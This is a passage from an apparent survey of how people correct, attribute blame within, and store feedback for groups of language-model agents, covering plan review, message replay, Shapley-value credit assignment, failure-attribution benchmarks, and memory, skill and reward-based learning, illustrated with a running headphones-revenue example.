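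In this test, whole-plan comments rarely disrupted the rest of the plan. For every type of repair, at least 97% of the subtasks that should have stayed the same did. However, these comments named the exact subtask and repair, and a vaguer comment might do more damage.

For the headphones report, the reviewer could select the database step and ask for "sales minus refunds", because this change only rewords a subtask. If the reviewer wanted a new subtask to fetch the refunds separately, commenting on the whole plan would be safer.

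Plan review may have fewer errors to catch as models improve. When He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the system could not read, while GPT-5-mini produced five faulty ones. But the test did not cover mistakes in carrying out the plans.

### Editing a message and rerunning the group

Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to change a finished step and rerun the task from there. AGDebugger, a tool for developers, allows this. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested it on five agents: an orchestrator, a coder, one that runs the code, one that reads files and one that browses the web.

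AGDebugger shows the developer every message with its sender and recipient. The developer can pause the group, send a new message to one agent or all of them, or edit an old message. The tool saves each agent's state before the group processes a message. When the developer edits a message, the tool restores the states from that moment and puts the new version in the queue. The original recipient gets it as if the sender had written it that way, and the agents generate everything after it again. The old run stays on the screen for comparison.

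In the headphones case, the important messages might be these:

1. The planner asks the database agent for net revenue and costs.
2. The database agent runs its query and returns a table.
3. The planner passes the table to the analyst.
4. The analyst returns the report.

If the reviewer adds "net revenue means sales minus refunds" to message 1, the database agent writes a new query, and messages 2 to 4 change as well. Editing the query directly leaves less room for misinterpretation, but the reviewer has to know the database language. Editing message 3 is too late because the database agent has already done its work and only the analyst will see the change.

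AGDebugger restores the state only approximately. For the web-browsing agent, it records the page's address and the position on the page, but not the website's internal state. It also can't undo actions outside the group. If the analyst had already emailed the report to the board, rerunning the query would produce a correct report but wouldn't recall the wrong one.

Epperson and colleagues had six people with experience of language models look for errors in failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. On average, they read for about ten of their 15 minutes before trying an edit. The researchers then gave eight other people a list of the errors found and 30 minutes to steer one failed run to the right answer. They made 24 edits, and two succeeded.

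Knowing what had gone wrong was often not enough, because participants also had to know how the agents worked. Some told the web-browsing agent to visit three websites, a reasonable request that failed because this agent handled only one task per instruction. Both successful participants changed messages near the start of the run. One told the group to find the answer with code instead of on the web, and the other told it to sort a table before reading it. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits may have less influence because the agents still have all the earlier messages in their context. Two successes are too few to establish this, but it fits the headphones example, where the earlier edit is the useful one.

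It is also hard to tell whether an edit worked. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a better result might be luck, and a real improvement might not show until several messages later. Epperson and colleagues recommend running the same edit several times. Rerunning the unedited message would also help, by showing how often the group gets the answer right without the edit.

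### Comments at set stages

A person doesn't have to follow 90 messages if the group stops at agreed points and shows its work. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies this to machine learning research. A person supplies an idea, and agents with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and engineer review the literature, run experiments and write a paper. The agents can do all of this alone in autonomous mode, but in co-pilot mode a researcher gives feedback on each stage, and later stages build on the revised work. According to *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on Agent Laboratory, the system sets these feedback points in advance, so the researcher doesn't have to decide when to step in.

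Papers produced in co-pilot mode received higher overall scores than those produced in autonomous mode, but there were trade-offs in experimental quality and usefulness. Schmidgall and colleagues link these to the difficulty of getting agents to do what the researcher has in mind. The researchers who guided the agents also evaluated the resulting papers, so they may have been generous towards work they had helped to shape. Replacing them with a model would not solve the problem, since the automated reviewer gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10 where human reviewers gave 3.8.

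The timing of a comment matters here too. While the agents write experiment code, a language model scores each version from 0 to 1 by how closely the code and its results match the plan. If the plan is flawed, code that follows it can still score highly. A comment on the plan changes both the code and the standard for judging it, but a comment on the finished paper comes too late to change either.

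Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that proposes research hypotheses, has a less rigid schedule. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025), scientists can set the goal and constraints, suggest their own hypotheses, refine the agents' ideas or comment in a chat. A supervisor agent interprets the goal and assigns work to agents that generate, criticise, rank and improve hypotheses. The hypotheses compete in a tournament and receive Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Because the agents work continuously, a scientist's suggestion can enter the tournament without the group restarting.

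In one test, the agents tried to improve biomedical experts' best guesses on 15 research problems. The ratings of the improved guesses rose over time and eventually passed those of hypotheses the agents had developed on their own. This suggests that starting from an expert's guess helps, but the system's own tournament produced the ratings, and Gottweis and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

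Laboratory experiments provide stronger evidence that the ideas are good. For example, some of the drugs Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia worked against the cancer cells in vitro. Experts took part in all three laboratory validations, so the results don't show how much the agents contributed on their own. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) accordingly claims only that candidates received in vitro support "in expert-guided settings".

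*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system that more clearly separates working with a scientist from working without one. In automatic mode, an agent proposes a hypothesis and passes it straight to the agent that directs the analysis. In the other mode, a scientist selects and edits the hypotheses first. Because the scientist makes these changes before the analysis starts, they affect the whole round. The report from that round goes into a memory that can inform later hypotheses.

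Such checks fit naturally into software companies, where engineers already review one another's work. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, built a system called HULA for its own engineers. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* describes how the system reads a work item, drafts a plan, writes the code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's software. An engineer works with a planning agent and a coding agent throughout. The engineer's feedback on the plan can change what the coding agent writes, and the agent then revises the code in response to further feedback.

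*A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) reports a trial on 663 real work items. Engineers approved 82% of the plans but merged only 56 pull requests, or about 8% of the items. Plans that look right are evidently much easier to produce than code that engineers want to keep. Engineers agreed with the output more often when they had written fuller descriptions of the work and reviewed what the agents produced. Atlassian later reported about 900 merged pull requests, which shows wider use but not a higher success rate.

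Measuring how much the engineers' feedback improves the code is harder. *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents* (2025), a follow-up from Atlassian, reports that running unit tests, which check small parts of a program, takes a lot of computing power, and that scores vary when language models judge the code instead.

More recent designs need human attention at fewer points. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which compares its approach with HULA's, concentrates people's effort on consequential decisions and creates a machine-readable record each time work passes from one state to the next. Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* recommends letting a coding agent prepare low-risk, reversible security fixes, but showing severe problems to an engineer before any agent changes anything. In the headphones case, the company might let the group draft reports freely but require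 a check of the revenue table before a report goes to the board.

### Where corrections fail

Vague comments are a particular problem in groups because more than one agent may have to interpret them. Suppose the finance reviewer writes "make sure revenue is right". The planner might turn this into "double-check the revenue totals", and the database agent might rerun the same query and confirm the same wrong figures. In the AGDebugger study, 14 of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific. In one run, which had to find a baseball player's statistics, the original instruction was to identify the player with the most walks, and a participant changed it to sorting the table by walks and using the first row. Participants in He and colleagues' study seem to have expected the planner to need this kind of detail, since 169 of their 178 comments told it what to do and the other nine described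 what was wrong.

Even a clear instruction can get lost between agents. When an AMBIPOM user comments on selected boxes, the planner does not receive the earlier conversation. The researchers left it out because irrelevant details can cause formatting errors. If the user had said earlier that refunds count against revenue, the planner would see that rule only if it had already written it into the selected boxes. In Magentic-UI, an agent can change its approach within a step without going back to the orchestrator, so its actions may drift from the plan the user approved.

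One remedy is to put corrections where every agent can find them. *iReDev* (2025) describes a group of agents that writes requirements for new software. The group pauses for comments whenever it produces an important document, and saves them in a shared store that later agents read. This would let the database agent see the refund rule. But the comment should also name the agent that has to apply the rule, so that the group doesn't subtract the refunds twice.

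Most of these corrections only last for one task. Editing a message in AGDebugger changes that run but not the agents' standing instructions. The tool also let participants change those instructions, but nobody did, apparently because they were afraid of breaking an agent they didn't fully understand. Magentic-UI can save a plan for reuse, but this carries a correction into later tasks only if the saved version includes it.

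## Finding which agent a judgement is about

A person who edits the database query has already worked out which agent was at fault. Most reviewers judge only the final report, so someone else has to decide which agent's work to change.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, state the problem for a planner, a database agent and an analyst, the same roles as in the headphones example. A run leaves a trace of T messages from n agents, and the final output gets one score R between 0 and 1. Attribution means finding a share φ(i) for each agent i so that

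φ(1) + φ(2) + … + φ(n) = R

and then dividing each agent's share among its messages. Dividing a dialogue's rating among its turns is a similar problem, but there the rater heard every turn. The finance reviewer saw only the analyst's report.

The simplest rule gives every agent the same share, R/n. Suppose a correct report earns the group one point and a wrong one loses it a point. Each of the three agents then loses a third of a point for the headphones report, so training would discourage the planner's sound request and the analyst's correct arithmetic as much as the faulty query. A fourth agent that replied "looks good" to everything would receive a quarter of a point for each report the others got right.

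Some of this error cancels out over many runs, because sound work appears more often in good reports than in bad ones. Longer traces require more runs for this to happen. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites a commercial system whose runs reach 1,500 coordinated steps. A single message explaining why a plan won't work can save a run of that length, but splitting credit equally would give that message no more credit than a routine status update.

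### The Shapley value

In cooperative game theory, Lloyd Shapley proposed a fairer rule in 1953. Each player gets the difference it makes, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

Suppose the company tests its agents on 100 old questions with known answers, and they get 40 right. The database agent leaves out refunds, and the analyst sometimes subtracts the wrong quarter's costs. Correcting only the database agent raises the number of right answers to 70, correcting only the analyst raises it to 50, and correcting both raises it to 90.

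| Order of corrections | Gain from the database agent | Gain from the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent, then analyst | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Analyst, then database agent | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The shares add up to the total gain of 0.5. Making both corrections gains 0.1 more than the sum of their separate gains, because a report needs both the right figures and the right arithmetic, and the Shapley value splits that extra 0.1 evenly between them. The planner's share is zero because its work needed no correction. Equal shares would have assigned each of the three agents about 0.17, giving the planner part of the blame for errors it didn't make.

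For n agents the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of agents that doesn't include i. v(S) is the accuracy when the agents in S are corrected, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those agents come before i.

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added agent. Two agents have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. With 100 test questions, ten agents would need 102,400 runs, and a person or an automated grader has to score each one. Yang and colleagues suggest randomly sampling a few hundred of the orders in which agents could be added. For ten agents this doesn't reduce the work, since 200 orders with ten measurements each require 2,000 measurements, more than the 1,024 combinations. For twenty agents, it replaces more than a million combinations with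 about 4,000 measurements. Sampling doesn't help when the orchestrator creates agents during the run, because the formula assumes a fixed set of agents.

The result also depends on what an agent is compared with. The example compares each agent with a corrected version of itself, which shows where a repair would help most. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much the group depends on an agent by replacing it with a stand-in, such as a database agent that always returns an empty table. The database agent might then get most of the credit for a good report even if its queries were the weakest part of the work, because the report would have no figures without it. Yang and colleagues warn that a poor stand-in makes specialists look too valuable. The agents' shares of the credit add up to the whole score only if a group made entirely of stand-ins scores zero.

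### What people find when they read the trace

A person can also read the trace and look for the mistake, instead of testing combinations. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts did this for 184 failed runs from 127 groups of agents. A program had assembled 126 of the groups to answer particular questions. The other was Magentic-One, a five-agent system designed by hand. The resulting dataset, Who&When, records which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step.

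The experts looked for the decisive error in each trace, which the researchers define as the earliest mistake whose correction, with the later steps adjusted to match, would have turned failure into success. The definition describes an experiment, but the experts applied it by reading and discussing the traces, so their labels record what they believed would have fixed the run.

Labelling took the annotators 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. When an agent failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the pages themselves to see whether the information was there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and disagreed about some of these until they discussed them.

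Annotators could disagree even about the headphones report. The query looks like the decisive error, but the planner could have prevented it by writing "subtract refunds". An annotator who considers "net revenue" too vague would have to blame the planner, because its message came first.

People can also classify a failure without deciding whose fault it was. MAST, a taxonomy from 2025, has 14 types of failure in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses the taxonomy, reports that a language model applying the same labels agreed with experts with a kappa of 0.77.

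A type of failure can suggest a remedy, such as adding a check on revenue figures, but it doesn't identify the agent to correct. The types also fit some groups of agents better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues developed MAST on systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. Several of its types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise in the same way when each agent keeps a private context.

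### How well models find the fault

Twenty-seven minutes per failure is too slow for a company with hundreds of complaints, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the agent and step responsible. They tried three methods with GPT-4o: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole trace was best for finding the agent, with 53.5% correct on average. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but only 14.2% of its answers were correct. On the longest traces, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

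Those figures are now out of date. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same dataset. None of the methods below had access to the correct answer to the group's question.

| Method | Right step, generated groups | Right agent, generated groups | Right step, Magentic-One | Right agent, Magentic-One |
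|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading the whole trace (2025) | 13.5% | 51.1% | 3.5% | 53.4% |
| Opus 5 reading the whole trace (2026) | 46.4% | 67.2% | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Opus 5 with an influence graph (2026) | 55.2% | 71.2% | 29.3% | 63.8% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model. The rest came from the influence graph, which shows what each part of the run received, what it produced and which errors were passed on to later parts. Opus 5 builds the graph, then works backwards from a suspicious result. It shifts the blame to an earlier step only if the original trace supports doing so. In the headphones case, it would go from the analyst's profit figure to the table without refunds, and from there to the planner's request. Since the request was sound, the blame would stay with the database agent.

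The model still finds the exact step in fewer than a third of Magentic-One's failures. There are only 58 of these traces, so the graph's advantage over the plain trace amounts to four more correct answers. Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers for the generated groups fell within three steps of the right one, but that is a wide margin in traces that are at most ten steps long.

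A model also has to detect that something is wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that models judging the same failures gave different detailed causes.

Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, which depended on experts' opinions. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, that avoids this problem. Its creators inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that models now find the fault almost every time in single-agent traces, so it tested only traces from groups.

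The inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and the known cause of a failure may not be the only one. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers. In the headphones case, either a clearer request or a better query would have saved the report, and a company may prefer to fix whichever is easier.

### Dividing a score among messages

Yang and colleagues propose going further and giving every message a share of the score. For a successful run, they first calculate each agent's Shapley value. A judge then labels each of the agent's messages +1 if it furthered the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it worked against it and 0 if it did neither. A message's share is

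r(i,t) = φ(i) × [ 1/k + λ (s(i,t) − s̄(i)) ]

where k is the number of messages the agent sent, s(i,t) is the message's label, s̄(i) is the agent's average label and λ, at most 0.5, sets how much the labels matter. Suppose the database agent earned 0.35 and sent two messages, a useful query (+1) and a note that the query was running (0). With λ at 0.5, the query gets 0.26 and the note 0.09. The total is right, but the note still earns something for doing nothing.

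A failed run has no credit to divide, so the method looks for the first message after which a judge considers the run off track. Repeatedly halving the trace finds this message in about four checks for a 16-message run. Halving works only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. Suppose message 7 contains an error, message 10 repairs it and message 12 introduces another. The judge finds a problem when checking the run after message 8, so the search identifies message 7, which did no lasting harm. The judge also has to recognise the error, and a query that leaves out refunds might look fine to it.

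Yang and colleagues' paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Similar ideas have had some success in training, though with different ways of assigning blame. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FloWright, a system that uses the execution record to penalise each role by the share of its own steps that caused a failure. One faulty step out of four gives a penalty of 0.25. Training several roles together in this system raised a small model's accuracy from 32.1% to 37.1%, although the penalty was only one part of the reward. An agent whose faulty query ran without an error would probably escape the penalty.

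In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask another model whether each step made progress and add its answers to the training signal. This raised the success rate on simulated household tasks from 66.3% to 90.0%. In an online shopping task, untrained agents usually bought the wrong product, so purchases in general got low scores. Training on those scores would have taught the agents to browse without buying. The researchers solved this by comparing purchases only with other purchases. The experiments involved single agents, so they don't show that the method can divide credit within a group.

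### Comparing several runs of the same question

An error in a bad report is often easier to see with a good report beside it. If one run subtracts refunds and gets the headphones right, and another doesn't subtract refunds and gets the headphones wrong, the difference suggests that the error came from the database agent.

*CANTANTE* (Zehle, 2026) uses such comparisons to improve agents' prompts. The system creates several versions of each agent's prompt, combines them into complete groups and runs the groups on the same questions. A language model reads the agents' outputs and the final scores from three runs at a time and gives each agent a credit between −1 and +1. The system then averages these credits over many questions to select which prompts to keep and develop.

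On a set of school maths problems, this raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.3%, compared with 69.8% for the best rival method. On a programming test it reached 41.9%, compared with 23.0%. On questions that required combining facts from several documents, it scored 11.9%, slightly below the best rival's 14.2%.

Zehle also tested equal credit by giving every agent the group's score. In one maths experiment, this reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 70.6% after the same number of training steps. When the money saved on attribution was spent on extra steps, accuracy recovered to 79.6%. So equal credit still works, but more slowly, at least in a group this small.

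The comparison needs enough runs to distinguish between the agents. With only two runs at a time, accuracy fell by 54.4 points, probably because several prompts changed at once and a single pair of runs couldn't show which change mattered. None of the groups had more than four agents, and larger groups would give the model much longer traces to read.

### Replaying an edited message

The most direct test is to edit a message and rerun the group, as AGDebugger allows. If the group produces a correct report in two of ten reruns with the original query and in eight of ten with the edited query, the edit raises the success rate by about 60 percentage points.

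*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) works out when such a test is valid. Both versions have to start from the same state, including the state of any website, database or other tool, and the rest of the run has to follow the same rules. Pasting the old conversation back into the model isn't enough, because this restores the text but not the state of the tools. If these conditions are met, the average difference between the versions estimates the effect of replacing that message with that particular alternative. Using an empty reply as the alternative would estimate a different effect.

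Reading old traces can't replace the test either. Suppose the database agent subtracts refunds in half the quarters and every report is correct. Subtraction may have been essential in those quarters and would have made no difference in the others, in which case it helps on average. Or it may have made no difference in those quarters and would have counted refunds twice in the others, in which case it hurts on average. The traces and scores are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them even whether subtraction helps or hurts.

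Replays are slow and sometimes impossible, so some methods use a model to predict what would have happened. In Zhang's May 2026 survey of training for groups of agents, C3 was the only method that explicitly estimated the effect of individual messages this way. Zhang argues that such predictions are not evidence of causation unless researchers check them against real replays.

### When the score comes from a person

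All the training experiments in this section used automatic scores, such as code tests or comparisons with a known answer. Zehle leaves human preferences to future work. People did label the faults in Who&When, but benchmark answers had already determined which runs failed.

Human scores would make the comparisons much harder. CANTANTE normally tries nine versions of each agent's prompt, so a reviewer might have to judge nine reports on the same question. Replays also need many judgements, and because reviewers often disagree, some differences in score between runs would come from the reviewers rather than the agents. If a reviewer approves a report with a silent defect, even perfect attribution would credit the faulty query.

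A person can supply more than a score. In Zhang and colleagues' 2025 tests, telling GPT-4o the right answer helped all three methods find the responsible agent in both the generated groups and Magentic-One. The largest improvement on the generated groups was from 30.1% to 44.1%. A reviewer who writes "the headphones lost $30,000" provides this kind of information, and one who mentions refunds narrows the search further. *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution without the right answer, which is closer to the situation of a company whose reviewer only marks a report wrong.

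Waiting for more than one complaint also helps. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but all of them correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure. A company that can't tell which agent spoiled one report may still be able to tell, after fifty bad reports, which agent needs attention.

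## Storing feedback in memory, instructions and rewards

Editing a message in AGDebugger fixes only that run, so the database agent will leave out the refunds again next quarter. To make the correction last, the company can save the reviewer's comment in memory, rewrite an agent's instructions, or turn the comment into a reward and train on it.

### Saving a comment in memory

An early system of this kind, *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022), used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It had the model state how it understood each question along with its answer. When a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 replied that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user could tell that the model had looked for a similar sound, and explained that "similar to" refers to meaning. Users can catch this sort of mistake without knowing the right answer.

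The system saved the comment with the question. When a new question came in, it looked for the most similar saved question and, if the match was close enough, added the old comment to the new question. So when the user asked for a word similar to "surprised", GPT-3 received the earlier explanation and gave a synonym.

In a test on relations between words, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of the questions correctly without the memory and 98% with it. Filling the prompt with recent comments, without selecting the relevant ones, gave 80% and cost about three times as much. On two tests of moral judgement, the memory raised accuracy from 48.3% to 60.0% and from 34.4% to 45.2%. A program simulated the user and took its comments from the test data, so they were always relevant and correct.

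The method relies on similar questions leading to similar mistakes, but related questions don't always look alike. Filling in a false time sheet and telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party both involve lying to someone in authority, but their descriptions share few words. On the harder moral test, a standard search for similar text gave 38.5% accuracy. The 45.2% result came from a search that first guessed what comment would help and then looked for one like it. Likewise, if the system saves the finance reviewer's comment with "Which product lines lost money?", it may not find the comment when someone asks which products to discontinue.

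Newer systems turn feedback into general rules. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their company's shared memory system on customer service tasks at a simulated bank. After each conversation, the agent wrote a rule describing a situation and what to do in it. Each agent attempted 97 tasks four times.

| Feedback after each attempt | Success, Mistral Large | Success, Claude Sonnet 5 |
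|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | Not tested |
| Right or wrong, plus the correct actions after a failure | 17.0% | 39.7% |

When the agent was told only that it had failed, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead. Corrections supplied that information, but they came from the benchmark and were always right.

Almost all of the improvement came from repeated tasks. On their first attempt at a task, the agents did about as well as they did without a memory, even though the memory already held lessons from many other tasks. This is encouraging for a report the company produces every quarter, but it doesn't show that rules help with new kinds of work.

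The rules one agent writes can help another. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it read Sonnet 5's rules, more than when it read its own. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral Large's rules. The two models worked on the same tasks separately.

### Comments that don't fit or no longer apply

A saved comment can be too general or go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with a user named Kate, whose favourite drink is Coke. The agent notes this and brings Kate a Coke on a day when Kate is sleepy and wants tea. It corrects the note, but by the next day Kate has switched from tea to coffee. Both times the agent has a clear note, so it does not ask Kate first.

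In their system, a language model merges each correction into the most similar existing note if the two are close enough. Otherwise the correction becomes a new note. The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences changed partway through. In household tasks after the change, the full system succeeded 68.8% of the time and an agent with no memory 44.8%. An agent that could ask questions beforehand but not receive corrections afterwards succeeded only 35.7% of the time, so its outdated notes were worse than having none. In online shopping, however, the agent with outdated notes scored 56.0%, against 27.0% for the one without a memory, so old notes can still be useful when only part of what they record has changed.

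Liang and colleagues also show why corrections after the fact matter. If preferences change K times over T tasks, an agent that learns from its first error after each change makes at most about K errors of this kind. Without corrections, the expected number of such errors grows in proportion to T. The proof assumes that each correction reveals the right action and that the agent stores it properly.

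Often nobody corrects the old note. Suppose the company moves to a new accounts table in which revenue already excludes refunds, and nobody tells the database agent to drop its rule. The agent then subtracts the refunds a second time.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 cases in which new information implicitly invalidates an old memory. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. In the easier cases, it recognised that a fact was outdated 92% of the time when asked directly whether it still held, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if it were still true. A manager who asks for "the usual refund adjustment" would likewise be assuming that the old adjustment still applies.

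Errors can start when the system saves the new information. In LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, the search for related entries found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those for updating. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that, as it saves new information, labels each related entry as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. On the team's own test, the prototype scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. On ordinary requests that didn't mention the old fact, it scored only 32% and 43% for the two types of conflict.

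When one stored fact is contradicted, it is also unclear how much else in memory is wrong. The new accounts table might affect only the refund rule, or it might make every note about the old table useless. *RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes a small program that chooses between suppressing one stored fact and suppressing the whole store. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) proposes deleting records that did not help when agents used them before. That requires scoring the tasks that used those records, and a report with an undetected defect would make a bad record look helpful.

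Two comments can also conflict when both are right. Finance wants revenue after refunds, while a sales manager who is measuring demand may want it before refunds. Liang and colleagues keep each user's notes separate, which avoids the conflict, but the agent then never applies a rule learned from one accountant when it works for the rest of the department. Madaan and colleagues left incompatible entries from several users as an open problem. In this case, saving the purpose along with the rule would be enough, such as "for profit reports, subtract refunds".

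### Rewriting instructions and skills

A memory entry is useful only if the agent finds it. The company could instead put the refund rule in the database agent's standing instructions, which the agent reads every time. Long instructions take a lot of compute to process, so developers also use skills. A skill is a file with a short description of when to use it and detailed steps, which the agent opens only when needed.

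*MASkills* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a group its own library of skills and revises the libraries after each batch of tasks. A language model judges the work, but the later steps could also start from people's comments.

The software logs which agent used which skill and when. The critic reads the trace and writes an assessment of each skill, comparing what happened with what it thinks would have happened without that skill. It doesn't rerun the group to find out. A model turns each assessment into a suggested edit, then merges the suggestions from the whole batch and tries to resolve contradictions. The update is

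K(m+1) = Edit(K(m), G(m), G(m−1))

where K(m) is an agent's skill library in round m, G(m) is the merged advice from that round and G(m−1) is the advice from the round before. Including the earlier advice makes it less likely that one odd batch will reverse a useful change. The edit can refine a skill, add one, combine several or delete one.

Before keeping the new library, the system tries it on tasks that it set aside for testing. It keeps the edit only if

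J(new) ≥ J(old) − δ

where J is the average score on those tasks and δ allows for chance variation. If the old library scores 80% and δ is 2 points, the new one must score at least 78%.

This check matters more than any other part of the system that the researchers tested. Without it, the score on GAIA, the test of general assistants that Magentic-UI also used, fell from 23.3% to 13.5%, below the 18.4% listed for a simple agent with no learned skills. On questions that required combining facts from long conversations, the score fell from 17.2 to 6.6. The agents ran on small or older models, but the result is a reason not to put every comment straight into an agent's instructions.

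A bad refund rule will pass the check if none of the test questions involves returned goods. The check also tests each edit without changing the other agents' skills, so it can miss edits that conflict. Suppose the company drafts "subtract refunds" for both the database agent and an analyst that can look up refund totals. Each edit would improve the reports on its own and pass, but together they would subtract the refunds twice. The company would have to test the two edits together as well.

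### Turning comments into rewards

Some agents can't read comments. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained groups of reinforcement-learning policies, which are neural networks that learn from rewards which actions to choose. The policies are not language models, so the system uses one to translate what people say into rewards that the policies can learn from.

Most of the experiments use a version of the video game Overcooked, in which three chefs share a small kitchen and have to chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. Each chef sees only the area around it. A correct salad earns 200 points, but untrained chefs rarely deliver one, so they get little guidance from the game itself.

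Training pauses after every 5,000 episodes, and a person watches recordings of the chefs and comments in ordinary language. This happens at most five times. GPT-4o then works out which chef each part of the comment concerns, or whether it applies to all of them. It also selects a reward template and fills in the details. If the person wants the red chef to fetch the onion, the new reward for that chef is

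R = −‖position of chef − position of onion‖

One reward template gives a chef −5 for being five squares from the onion and −1 for being next to it, so moving closer raises the reward. Other templates reward a particular action, such as chopping, or a result, such as a chopped tomato.

The new reward joins the game's original one and any from earlier comments. Each chef learns from the weighted sum

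R(total) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w(M)R(M)

The system gives each new reward a starting weight, shrinks the older weights, and rescales them all to add up to 1. For example, with a starting weight of 0.5 for the first comment and a decay factor of 0.9 for the original reward, the comment's weight becomes 0.36 and the original reward's becomes 0.64. After more training, the system checks whether the chefs now score better on the original reward. If they do, it raises the comment's weight by a fixed amount. Otherwise, it lowers the weight by the same amount, but never below zero.

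The baselines were two standard training methods, IPPO and MAPPO, and an average of two methods designed for this version of the game. M3HF, which is built on IPPO, did better than all of them in three kitchens and with two recipes. In a divided kitchen with a three-vegetable salad, M3HF scored 164.8 after 400 rounds of training, while IPPO scored 19.2 after 400 rounds and 27.4 after 1,000. A method that used extra rewards the researchers had written in advance scored 94.9 at best. Those rewards sometimes sent several chefs to the same object, a problem that a person watching the recordings could see and correct.

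A further test in the same kitchen shows which parts of the method matter. The full method's reported score is lower here than in the earlier test, so the scores in this test can be compared only with each other.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Comments only once, at the start | 43.1 |
| Comments turned into rewards without sorting them by chef | 45.3 |
| Comments sorted by chef, weights not adjusted | 68.7 |
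| Full method | 102.7 |

Assigning comments to the right agent therefore helped considerably, even with only three agents. The researchers also report better results than the baselines on most measures in a five-a-side football game, where people advised players, for example, to run into space. When the researchers replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that accepts video input, its advice was too vague to help much.

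To test poor feedback, the researchers simulated a reviewer who praised badly coordinated chefs and said there was nothing to improve. The chefs performed slightly worse than with plain IPPO. The small drop is reassuring about useless comments, but praise without instructions is an easier test than a confident order to send the wrong chef for the onion.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the benefits of helpful comments add up, while bad comments cause only a limited loss. The proof assumes that the system measures changes in performance accurately. The limit on the loss is loose, since with the settings used in Overcooked it is 200 times the largest change in the reward for any single step.

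The discounting also requires a reliable score to begin with. The chefs share one reward, so if good advice to one chef arrives in the same round as bad advice to another, both pieces of advice gain or lose weight together. The problem is bigger for the headphones report, where an automatic score might check only that the query runs and the arithmetic is right. Subtracting refunds wouldn't raise that score, so the system would treat the reviewer's correct comment as a poor one.

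Groups of language models can also learn by updating their parameters, for example using reward models trained on people's ratings or, as in the HILA system, experts' answers. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what one agent can learn when a user judges each task only once. A single judgment doesn't show what a better attempt would have looked like, so the agent repeats the task in saved copies of its workspace, scores the new attempts using the user's feedback, and trains on them. With two small models, this improved performance more than the memory and skill methods tested. The users were simulated and the study compared particular methods, so the result doesn't show whether training parameters is generally better than storing feedback as memories or skills.

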